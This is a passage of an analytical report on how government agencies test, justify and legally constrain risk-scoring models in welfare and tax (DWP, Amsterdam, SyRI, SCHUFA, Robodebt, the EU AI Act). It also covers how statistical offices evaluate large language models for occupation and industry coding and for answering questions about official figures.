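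These comparisons also assume that the caseworkers were right. If a caseworker turned down an honest person, perhaps because the person could not supply a document in time, DWP counted the referral as a success and trained the model on that result. The first test of the BLS autocoder had the same flaw. Hiding the scores stops caseworkers from copying the model, but their own decisions can still be wrong.

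DWP could test its model for bias on only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, which was age. It asks claimants about the others in an optional questionnaire, but fewer than 70% of the people the model referred had given usable answers, and the department decided that such data might be misleading. It compared couples with single people, and people who reported an illness with people who did not, but warned that these comparisons were not substitutes for testing marriage and disability. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Stanford team that studied IRS audits had used names and addresses to make up for missing data on race, but DWP said that it could find no direct proxies.

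### Why DWP continued, and what critics answered

DWP concluded in July 2025 that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model while retraining it. Its main reason was that a person makes every decision. It also argued that the model was three times as effective as chance at finding fraud, and that referred claimants whose requests DWP approved waited only a day longer at the median. In its view, the alternative was to ask everyone for evidence, which would burden far more honest people.

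DWP's last argument is its strongest, but it isn't enough to justify keeping the model. The department could drop the model and keep its other controls, which Schofield says prevent much more fraud. The median delay counts only people whom a caseworker approved, and half of them waited at least that long. The National Audit Office noted that every referred claimant has to find and send more evidence, so the groups the model refers too often do more of that work.

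Critics attacked both the tool's benefits and the tests. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) reports that Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said such small savings raise doubts about whether the tool is proportionate. The requests rejected each year amount to less than 0.2% of the advances paid. Amnesty International argued that the department may have built a system that nobody can test for discrimination and then used this as an excuse. That is a strong charge, but the underlying problem is real, because DWP has fewer disparities to report when fewer people answer the questionnaire. DWP could ask a random sample of claimants to answer in confidence, with only statisticians seeing their answers.

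Campaigners had also spent years asking for basic information. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says that the model scores almost a million requests a year and that DWP went to court to keep details of its data risks secret. DWP withheld 17 fields from the register entry. Selman pointed out that people can appeal when a freedom of information request is refused, but not when information is missing from the register.

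Scrutiny of DWP's model continued in 2026 but settled little. DWP wrote to the spending committee on 10 July about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September, according to its listing of DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In August the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, closed its own inquiry. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown it confidential evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is weak reassurance, because nationality was not an input to Amsterdam's model either, and the first version of that model was still almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities.

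In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the results were for each protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use AI models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This may be literally true, because the advances model sends requests to caseworkers for review, but the reply did not mention that model. By November the department was testing another model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

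### When would each office have stopped?

Amsterdam had written down its model's purpose and ran a fixed-term pilot with a decision at the end. The city published no numerical limits, so the decision still required some judgement. But the model had to beat the caseworkers, and it led to more investigations with about the same success. The city also had an easy alternative, because the caseworkers could resume the screening.

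According to its register entry, DWP will retrain the model if its performance drops significantly or a fairness check finds disparities. Neither result leads to switching it off, and the department has named no minimum saving or maximum disparity for keeping it in use. This rule is reasonable for a tool that has already proved its worth, but the evidence for the advances model is thin. The UK's test, which compares the model with random selection, is also easy to pass. Amsterdam's rejected model did about as well as its caseworkers, so it would have passed that test if they were better than chance.

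Amsterdam and the UK chose differently partly because a wrong flag in Amsterdam could lead to a home visit, while in the UK it usually means a request for documents and a short delay. It is fair to hold Amsterdam's model to a higher standard. Amsterdam may have stopped too early, since it could have raised the cut-off and tried again with caseworkers screening a random half of the applications. But another trial would have cost more money and put more applicants through an experiment, after one attempt to fix the model had already reversed its bias.

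DWP could adopt a stopping rule without giving up its model. It already has a control group, which Amsterdam lacked, and could set in advance the lowest share of correct referrals it will accept, overall and for each age group. It could also compare the model with its existing rules instead of with chance. If the model found nothing that those rules missed, DWP could switch it off without losing any protection against fraud.

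### Models that only speed up approvals

The US Social Security Administration uses a model for the opposite purpose, to speed up approvals of disability benefits. In its quick disability determination process, software picks out applications that are very likely to succeed and easy to verify. An examiner then approves the claim ahead of the queue if the evidence in the file is strong enough. If the examiner cannot approve it in full, the claim goes through the ordinary process, so a mistaken pick takes a little of the agency's time and barely affects the applicant.

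This design removes the worst harm but can still be unfair. For example, if people in one group see doctors less often and have thinner medical files, the model may recognise their strong claims less often, and they would wait longer than equally ill people in other groups. Amsterdam's measure would show no problem, because nobody in the group is wrongly flagged. To detect the gap, the agency would have to compare the groups' true positive rates, the share of each group's eventually approved claims that the model picked out early.

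## What does the law demand before a model is used on individual people?

Amsterdam and DWP each chose how to judge their own welfare model, but courts and regulators apply standards that an agency can't choose. A scheme that fails them can end however well its model predicts. An agency needs legal authority for the data it uses, and its system must be proportionate and open to checking. A person must make the important decisions, and the results must be correct and open to challenge. There are well-documented cases for each of these demands.

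### May an agency train a model on old cases?

When someone is on long sick leave, NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, must hold a meeting by week 26 with the employee, the employer and whoever certified the illness, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. Staff have to decide in week 17 whether to hold it, so they must guess who will be back at work nine weeks later. NAV suspected that it was holding too many meetings and built a model to predict how long an absence would last. An adviser would see the prediction, with three factors pointing to a longer absence and three to a shorter one, and then decide whether to hold the meeting.

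In spring 2021 NAV took the almost finished tool to the Norwegian data protection authority's sandbox, which gives non-binding advice. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, a public body may process health data for its official tasks only if national law supports it. The more intrusive the processing, the clearer that law has to be. The project's final report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), applied this test separately to using the model and to building it.

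NAV probably had authority to use the model, because the law already required it to judge whether each meeting was needed. But to build the model, it wanted to use the records of many people who were no longer ill, including their diagnoses, earlier absences and free-text comments from sick notes. The law let NAV collect information to decide a particular case but did not mention reusing former patients' records to develop software. The report called the legal basis for this reuse doubtful and treated lawful training as a condition for lawful use, so the doubt affected the whole project.

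The regulator's remedy was a new law. The English summary of the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *NAV* adds that laws on personal data are seldom written in a way that permits machine learning. The Amsterdam and UK models also learned from past cases, so many agencies face the same question. The demand matters even when the records never leave the building, because it rests on the principle that the German judges applied to the 1983 census, that people should be able to foresee what an office will do with their data. No court has tested the Norwegian reading, and the report left the final responsibility with NAV.

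The sandbox also exposed a conflict between privacy and fairness. NAV wanted to check whether the model treated groups differently, but such a check requires its own legal basis if it uses information the model does not.

### Why the Hague court stopped SyRI

The Dutch government's Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) let municipalities, benefits offices, the tax authority and other agencies pool their records and compare them with a risk model to list people worth investigating for benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups sued the state, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

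Under Article 8, a state's interference with private life must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary and proportionate. The judges held that a risk report had no legal consequence in itself but significantly affected the person, who could be investigated as a result. They accepted that the aim was legitimate, because fraud undermines the welfare system. The state may use new technology against fraud, they held, but a government that does so has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. They did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to provide a proper basis in law, because it was disproportionate anyway.

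The state kept SyRI's risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour, and the law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The state assured the court that the model was simple, but the judges could not verify this. They also saw a risk of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts and nobody outside could check whether the model linked fraud to poverty or migration background. The decree listed 17 broad categories of data, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed them all. Together, these faults meant that the law did not strike a fair balance, and the court declared it to have no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

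The state lost because it could not show that it had guarded against inaccuracy and discrimination in SyRI. The judges had no means of telling whether the system was inaccurate or had discriminated. The ruling weakens the argument for secrecy that the IRS and DWP also use. An agency may have good reason to hide its scoring rules from the public, but on the Hague court's reasoning, someone independent must then be able to examine them. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had submitted a brief criticising SyRI's effects on the poorest, and he called the ruling a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law.

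### When is a score already a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Agencies usually answer that their software only advises and that a person always decides. A ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in a case involving a private company weakens that argument.

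SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate whether people will repay loans. A woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after a bad report. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions. In the CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the judges tested the score against the three conditions in Article 22:

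- There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
- It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The score was therefore a decision in itself, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from anyone. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score was produced.

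Such a score is forbidden in principle, even if the person affected has not objected. The exceptions are a contract that requires the score, explicit consent, and a law with suitable safeguards. An agency would normally have to rely on such a law. The safeguards must include appropriate statistical methods, correction of errors, prevention of discrimination and a right to challenge the result before a human.

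The ruling's reach depends on what staff do with a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, pointed out that the judges relied on a factual finding about how banks behave. An agency whose staff often depart from the score is in a better legal position than one whose staff almost never do, even if their manuals are identical.

The effect on the person matters too, as the NAV report had already concluded about a fully automatic version of its tool. An invitation to the meeting might fall under Article 22, because the person must attend and can, in extreme cases, lose sick pay for staying away. A decision not to invite someone probably would not, provided that the person can really ask for a meeting.

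This reasoning gives a mixed answer for DWP's model for benefit advances. Caseworkers do not see the score, so it probably does not dictate whether they refuse a request. But no person decides to hold a payment back for review, which happens automatically when the score passes the threshold. The question would be whether the delay is significant. A day might not be, but a week without money for food could be. New EU rulings no longer bind the UK, which in 2025 replaced its own Article 22 with looser rules based on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

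An agency can measure that involvement. The NAV report warned that busy advisers might accept every prediction automatically and asked for routines to detect this. A high rate of agreement could mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking it. Suppose advisers follow a recommendation in 97% of cases. The agency could hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases and see how often advisers reach the same result without it. If they do so in 80% of them, seeing the recommendation accounts for the other 17 points. This comparison would measure how much the model influences advisers' decisions, but not whether it improves them.

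### An averaging formula that broke the law

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain the difference, the system spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and claimed back any benefit that seemed too high.

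An invented example shows the fault. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the formula finds an overpayment of

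13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

although she owes nothing. These errors do not cancel out across claimants. People claim benefits mostly when they earn little, so their average for the year is usually higher than their income while claiming, and the formula tends to invent debts.

Entitlement under Australian law depended on what a person earned each fortnight, and a yearly average is not evidence of that. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared the demand for her alleged debt invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

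The scheme also removed a check that might have caught the errors. Staff had previously asked employers for details when records disagreed, but Robodebt left claimants to find payslips that could be years old. From 2017, tribunal members set aside debts based on averaging when people appealed. The department did not take those cases to court, so it lost them one at a time and kept using the formula. An appeal can correct one person's case without changing the rule, unless someone is responsible for looking for patterns in successful appeals.

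The royal commission into Robodebt reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method might be unlawful. The warning was essentially right, but the government went ahead anyway.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada tries to settle such questions before a system starts. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, covers software that makes a decision about a person or contributes an assessment to one. This is broader than the wording of Article 22 because it includes systems that only make recommendations. Before launch, a department must complete a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The answers determine the system's impact level, which sets the department's duties.

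| Level | Expected effect on people | Who may take the final decision | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software alone | None required |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Software alone | At least one |
| III | High, lasting, hard to reverse | A person | At least one |
| IV | Very high, permanent | A person | At least two |

The department scores its own system as a percentage of the maximum risk, and a score above 50% puts it in level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, such as consultation and data checks, the questionnaire reduces the risk score by 15%. This would move a system that scores 58% down to level II, where software can make the final decision. The reduction rewards careful preparation, but it doesn't change the effect on a person wrongly refused a benefit.

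A directive like this would have covered Robodebt, because the directive's rules apply whether or not a system learns from data. The rules might have stopped Robodebt, depending on how honestly officials filled in the form.

### Benefits and tax under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies most of its requirements to uses it classes as high-risk. These include uses in public benefits because, as *Recital 58* explains, claimants typically depend on the payments and are in a weak position relative to the office that pays them. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system.

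The European Commission has published examples of which software counts as high-risk. Software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler then takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Models like Amsterdam's and DWP's would therefore be covered, even if a person always makes the decision. Software that only sends an application to the right office is outside the category. A tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler is exempt if the handler still reviews the relevant information in the reports. The Commission's guidelines on these categories were still drafts in May 2026. According to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

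The EU AI Act treats tax more lightly than benefits. Under Recital 59, systems for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities do not count as high-risk law enforcement, and the Act has no separate high-risk category for tax. A model that picks tax returns for audit would therefore usually not face these duties, while a similar model that picks benefit claims would. This distinction is hard to defend, because some tax credits work much like benefits. In the United States, the racial gap in audits arose mostly among people claiming such a credit, and a similar European scheme would fall on the boundary between tax and benefits. Tax offices in the EU must still obey the GDPR and Article 8, and SyRI's targets included tax fraud.

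The high-risk rules for benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The rules cover a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An office that launches a fraud model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design would therefore have more than two and a half years before the rules apply to it.

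Officially, the delay happened because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated that month. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time. In *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, Mir judged the original Act a remarkable step forward for public authorities, despite some questionable solutions.

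The July amendments also let suppliers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if anonymous or synthetic data would not be adequate. They must not pass the data on, and they must delete them afterwards. This deals with part of the conflict that NAV ran into. But the amendments do not require an agency that uses a model built by someone else to test it for bias, so the agency can still avoid finding bias by not collecting the data.

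### Have registers and assessments changed any decisions?

The UK and the Netherlands also rely on public registers of algorithms. The UK launched a standard format for register records in November 2021, published the first records in 2022 and made them compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's spending committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The Dutch national register opened in December 2022, with no general legal duty to use it. In Canada, researchers at Western University listed about 300 automated tools across the federal government in 2024, when departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of those tools make no decisions about people, so the gap, though large, overstates the number of missing assessments.

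Register entries can also mislead, as Amsterdam's does about its abandoned model, or leave a lot out, as DWP's does. Journalists and lawyers can learn from a register that a system exists, which is usually the first thing they need to know. Documented cases of an agency changing or dropping a model because of its register entry are hard to find.

The evidence for assessments is a little better. DWP's fairness analysis led it to retrain its model, though it kept the model in use. NAV entered the sandbox with a tool nearly ready for use and was advised that it needed a new law. Amsterdam stopped because of the results of its trial and pilot. In these cases somebody tested a particular system or legal claim rather than only filling in a form. In Robodebt, however, a sound warning had no effect because officials were free to ignore it.

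The public record probably understates what assessments achieve, because a department that drops an idea halfway through Canada's questionnaire never launches a system and so doesn't have to publish anything. Governments could find out what assessments achieve more cheaply than by commissioning new studies if they required agencies to register each system when planning starts and, if they abandon it, to keep the entry and record the reason.

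## Can large language models meet the standards of official statistics?

The tests and legal rules described so far assume that an agency can name the model it used, store it and run it again. This is harder with a large language model, a neural network that is trained on enormous amounts of text and follows written instructions, called prompts. Many of these models belong to private companies, which run them on their own computers and update them when they choose. Agencies are interested anyway, because such a model can classify survey answers without training data from the agency. It can also write program code, ask respondents follow-up questions and help the public find published figures.

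### Assistants for staff

Using language models to write program code raises the fewest problems. Staff can read the code, test it on last year's data and store it, and the model plays no part in producing the statistic afterwards. Siglaugsson's *Using Large Language Models to Streamline and Enhance R&D Surveys* describes how Statistics Iceland used ChatGPT and DeepSeek to help design database software that converts its survey results into the format Eurostat requires.

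Statistics Netherlands also prioritised assistants for its staff. It began investigating language models in September 2023. That December the Dutch government announced that its organisations could not, in principle, use services such as ChatGPT without a contract, because the suppliers generally could not show that they complied with privacy and copyright law. The office therefore studied only open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. According to *How to cope with innovation and the pace of change* (Ponsen, Puts and Toepoel, 2025), the team first tried to sort every use into a type with its own rules, but some cases did not fit. It wrote general guidelines instead, and admits that statisticians still need more practical ones.

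From mid-2024 the office tested two assistants on its own computers. Fifty people tried one for drafting, summarising and searching, and 20 tried one for programming. Users were generally satisfied, although the team had feared that people used to commercial products would be disappointed. The paper recommended giving both assistants to all staff and buying the hardware to run them. It also recommended further research before any niche use, such as assigning industry codes to descriptions in the business register. Only a small group of experienced data scientists had tried such uses, and none of these uses had reached production by November 2025.

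This order makes sense, because a mistake in a draft is easier to catch than a mistake among a million coded records. But a person who types a question into a chat assistant may not check the answer, so the paper is wrong to claim that having a person type the question guarantees human oversight. The office's other condition, that staff take ownership of whatever the model produces, is a better safeguard, as long as managers enforce it.

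### Coding without training data

The US Census Bureau already codes jobs and industries with a language model, but most statistical offices are still experimenting. Their experiments usually use retrieval-augmented generation. Software finds the entries in the official classification that are closest in meaning to the survey answer and puts them in the prompt, and the language model picks one. Without this short list, a model choosing among hundreds of codes often makes up a code that doesn't exist.

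The UK's version pairs a small search model, MiniLM, with Google's Gemini-Pro. The ONS Data Science Campus's *ClassifAI* reports a test of the tool on thousands of labour market survey answers from October 2023 to March 2024. Among the answers that clerks could code, the tool's codes matched theirs more often than logistic regression's did, but the team called the improvement marginal and warned against using the tool in production without further checks.

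ClassifAI's more useful feature is that it can label an answer "uncodable" and suggest a follow-up question to clarify it. ONS built Survey Assist on this idea. If someone writes that they work in a "school", the tool can ask what type of school while they are still filling in the form. *SOCbot* (2026), a UK working paper, also tests a language model that measures and codes occupations during the survey. A good follow-up question can clarify ambiguous answers such as "firefighter/paramedic" in the US injury survey.

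*Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) compares several commercial models with the interviewers who normally assign occupation and industry codes. It checks both against 1,000 records that experts at the statistics agency had coded separately. The interviewers, who work with codebooks of 433 and 306 pages, matched the experts on about 51% of occupations and 48% of industries. The table shows how many percentage points better each model did.

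| Model | Occupation | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.8 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.2 | 15.7 |

GPT-5 Nano, which cost about $1 per 1,000 records, did as well as the full GPT-5 on occupations. Rossow and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to incomplete descriptions and mistakes by the experts. Suppliers have since released newer models, but those would have to work from the same incomplete descriptions.

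The comparison somewhat favours the models. Both the models and the experts worked from the interviewers' short notes, but the interviewers had heard the full replies, so some of their codes that were marked wrong may have been right. The team also chose 11 examples for the prompt after studying errors from earlier runs on the same records. It left those 11 out of the final test, but the remaining records were not entirely new to the people designing the prompt.

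Language models have a clearer advantage when an agency has no already-coded answers similar to the ones it needs to code. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) reports that older autocoders get 46% to 79% of codes right on data like their training data, but that three of them got only 17% to 26% right on other data. The paper's own system uses Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Without any coded answers to learn from, it matched the expert codes for 42.6% of 36,062 job descriptions from a health study in East Asia. Human coders agree with each other on 51% to 56% of such cases, so the system is somewhat worse than a person.

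### A language model that prepares the training data

Insee, France's national statistics institute, found a use for large language models that fits the older rules better. Since 2023, it has assigned industry codes to businesses with a small classifier trained on 2.7 million coded records. When Europe revised its industry classification, about 1.4 million of those records had an old code that split into several new ones, so a conversion table couldn't translate them.

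About 25 experts coded some 30,000 of the difficult records by hand. Insee gave the same records to open models on its own platform, along with the old code, the possible new codes and the official notes on each. It used Qwen, Qwen in a slower step-by-step mode, and Google's Gemma. Each was right on 75% to 76% of the records, and a majority vote among the three was right on 78%. Insee then had the models label about a million records and trained an ordinary classifier on them. Insee's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026) reports that this classifier is about 80% accurate, which matches the old one's performance on the old classification.

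Insee's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* calls the labelling a one-off experiment that is not meant to be reproducible in production. This is acceptable because the language models produce only a file of labels, which Insee can store along with the small classifier. The method could also help other agencies when their classifications change, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' did in 2023. Its weakness is that mistakes pass into the new training data. In about a tenth of the test cases, the old code was wrong, or at least did not lead to the right new one, so the models could not choose the right code from the list.

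### Asking a chatbot for an official figure

People increasingly get official figures from chatbots without visiting an agency's website. Conversable Economist's blog post *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) describes a test of how well this works. International Monetary Fund staff asked ChatGPT 25 times for the growth rates of the G7 economies from 2018 to 2025, as given in the latest issue of the fund's *World Economic Outlook*.

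| How the staff asked | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each time in a new conversation | 10 | 17% |
| With the publication itself loaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages must be shares of individual figures, because 14% of five answers is not a whole number. Each full table has 56 figures (seven countries for eight years), so a typical table in a new conversation would have had about ten correct. The last row is the most surprising, because ChatGPT had been given a document containing the right numbers.

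The wrong numbers were also believable. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) shows a chatbot's figure of 117.1 for government debt, when the fund had published 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. One likely cause of such errors is that agencies revise their figures, so a model's training data contain several versions of the same number. The OECD warned in July 2026 that footnotes can also be lost before the statistics reach the user. It cites a test in which researchers had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction.

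*StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund system that uses a language model only to turn the user's question into a database query. The official database then returns the published figure. *Responsible AI in Official Statistics with Cantabular* (2026) applies the same design to confidential microdata, with established software doing all the calculations and hiding any figure that could identify someone.

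Tebrake and colleagues say that this retrieves the exact published figure every time. It prevents invented numbers, but the model can still query the wrong series. "Inflation" in the United States could mean the consumer price index, its chained version or the price index for consumer spending, among others. A correct figure for the wrong series is hard to spot, so the tool should always show the series name, period and last revision date next to the number.

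### Why identical requests can give different answers

A language model writes its answer piece by piece. For each piece it gives every possible continuation a score, turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one at random. The formula is the one the Bureau of Labor Statistics used in its first autocoder, with one addition:

probability of k = exp(score of k / T) / sum over all j of exp(score of j / T)

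T is a setting called the temperature. If the model is choosing between two occupation codes whose scores are one point apart, it picks the higher-scoring code 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 84% of the time at 0.6, the setting Langezaal and colleagues used. Near zero, it almost always picks the higher-scoring code, but tiny rounding differences between computers can still change the result when the scores are nearly tied.

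One way to make a model's answers more stable is to ask it several times and take a vote. Langezaal and colleagues ran both the shortlisting and the final choice five times for every job description, which came to more than 360,000 requests. If a model picks the right one of two codes 70% of the time, two single runs agree 58% of the time. A vote of five runs is right 84% of the time, and two such votes agree 73% of the time. If the model picks the right code only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32% and makes it choose the wrong code more consistently.

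The simpler remedy is to store every answer, so that the agency can republish the same total from the stored codes, as it always has with codes assigned by people. But with only the stored answers, the agency cannot tell what the model would have done with a corrected input, and auditors cannot rerun the coding.

### When the supplier changes the model

In its October 2025 record for Survey Assist, ONS names Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model and says it may move to Gemini 2.0. ONS plans to run a fixed set of clerically coded answers through the tool regularly and after each update by Google. This should show whether a new version codes those answers differently, but a fixed set cannot show whether the tool copes with new kinds of jobs.

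An update can also change respondents' answers, because Survey Assist writes questions for them. If a new version asks about "school" in different words, people may reply differently, and the number of people in an industry could change for that reason alone. ONS can't repeat the interview with the old wording, so it needs to store each question with its answer and, for a while, use the old and new versions on random halves of the sample. This is becoming more urgent because ONS plans to make the survey that would use the tool its main source of labour market figures in 2027.

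Consumer chatbots can change without notice. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) tested them on statistical questions in June and July, when Google's chatbot and its search tool gave different answers. By September the two agreed, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. Any accuracy score for such a product, including the fund's score, therefore describes it only at the time of the test.

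An agency can ask for a dated version that the supplier promises not to alter, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. If a hosted model had caused the fault in ONS's 2021 occupation coding, which affected about 18 months of data, the version responsible might have been withdrawn before anyone needed to examine it. An agency can avoid this risk only by holding the model's files itself. But a model that stays the same falls behind newer ones. In the ranking that Statistics Netherlands consulted, the best open model was seventh in December 2023 and had fallen 90 places by June 2024. Statistics Netherlands also notes that people disagree about what "open" means, because many suppliers publish a model's files but not its training data.

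### The prompt as part of the method

Insee tested a Qwen model on the same 28,499 difficult records with two kinds of prompt, one with possible codes from the conversion table and the other with possible codes from a search program.

| Source of the possible codes | Right code on the list | Model picks it when listed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion table | 90.0% | 83.4% | 75.3% |
| Search program | 83.5% | 78.1% | 65.3% |

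The model was the same, so the ten-point gap came entirely from the list in the prompt. The order of the list can matter too, because, as Langezaal and colleagues note, language models tend to favour items near the beginning or end. Publishing only the model's name therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

The remedy is to log the full prompt, the listed codes and their order, the settings and the exact model for every record. Insee uses software that keeps each version of its prompt. Even so, its project page lists a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while its conference slides list one with 35 billion, so an outsider could not tell which to use. A complete log would show which model was used, but not how a small change in wording would affect the results, so staff have to repeat the accuracy test after every change to the prompt.

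### When the model has already seen the answers

Agencies publish their figures online, and suppliers train language models on text from the web, so a model tested on past statistics may be recalling them. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT to forecast US inflation. Forecasts recreated for past periods were about as accurate as those from existing methods, but forecasts collected in real time, before anyone knew the outcome, were mostly inaccurate and out of date. The most likely explanation is that the model had already read the past figures in its training data.

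An office that wants to use a language model for nowcasting should test it only on periods after the model's training ended. A quarterly series gives only four test results a year, and by the time there are enough of them, the supplier may have released a new model whose training data include those quarters. If the tool has web access, staff must switch it off during the test so that the tool can't look up the answer.

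This problem is less serious for coding. Training a model on the public classification does no harm, since human coders use it too. The danger is that the survey answers used for testing may be online with their correct codes. ONS avoids this by testing on internal survey responses coded by specialists, provided that the model's supplier does not keep the text it receives and train on it.

### What may leave the building?

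Survey answers can identify people even without names. ONS gives the example of someone whose job is "Prime Minister", or a self-employed investigator who names their own firm. An agency therefore has to know where a hosted model processes the answers and what the supplier keeps.

Public documents do not always make clear on what terms an agency uses an outside company's model. The ONS record has "No" under external supplier involvement, yet it names Google as the model's vendor. According to the record, security teams have approved the models, ONS does not use its data to train them, and nobody shares the data outside the office. Those assurances may be sound, but the text still goes to another company's model, and respondents could reasonably want to know the terms. An agency could publish those terms without revealing anything about respondents.

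Running an open model inside the agency avoids sending sensitive data to an outside provider, but often reduces accuracy. Statistics Norway wants to classify the purchases in its household budget survey into about 300 categories. In 2025, staff tested the free version of ChatGPT on non-sensitive data and found it about as accurate as a person. The smaller models that the office could run itself did worse, according to *Large language models for COICOP classification in Norway's household budget survey* (2026). Accuracy improved significantly when the team used larger open models and adapted the search step to the task. Insee's results also suggest that the accuracy gap is narrowing for offices with enough computing power and skilled staff.

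A local model may memorise some confidential answers if staff train it further on them, which is one reason the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not share its transformer. Models that process the answers without being trained on them, as Insee's do, avoid this risk. In the Cantabular design, a hosted model needs only the user's question and a description of the data, so the records can stay inside the agency.

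### Can tested performance replace inspection?

Nobody can trace how a language model chose a code through its billions of parameters. One argument for using one anyway is that agencies could not see how human coders reached their decisions either. They gave coders a rulebook and checked samples of their work. Langezaal and colleagues point out that the same coder may even give the same answer different codes on different days. The difference estimator also works with any model, however opaque, and the public can inspect how the agency draws and checks the random sample it uses.

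Clerks differ in some of the mistakes they make, so the errors of 50 clerks tend to offset each other to some degree, but a single model repeats its mistake on every similar answer. If many countries used the same model, their figures could share an error that comparing them would not reveal.

The tests depend on human judgement. When three Insee experts independently coded the same difficult cases, all three agreed on only 62% of them, though at least two agreed on 96%. A model that matches the experts 78% of the time may therefore be more or less accurate than 78%.

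A model's own account of its answer cannot replace inspection either. Insee had its models rate their confidence in each code, and all of them were overconfident. Raising the confidence threshold discarded many correct codes for little gain in accuracy, which weakens the main control used with earlier autocoders. Disagreement between several runs or models may be a better sign of error, but an office would have to test that too. Langezaal and colleagues add that a plausible written explanation may persuade an expert to accept a wrong code.

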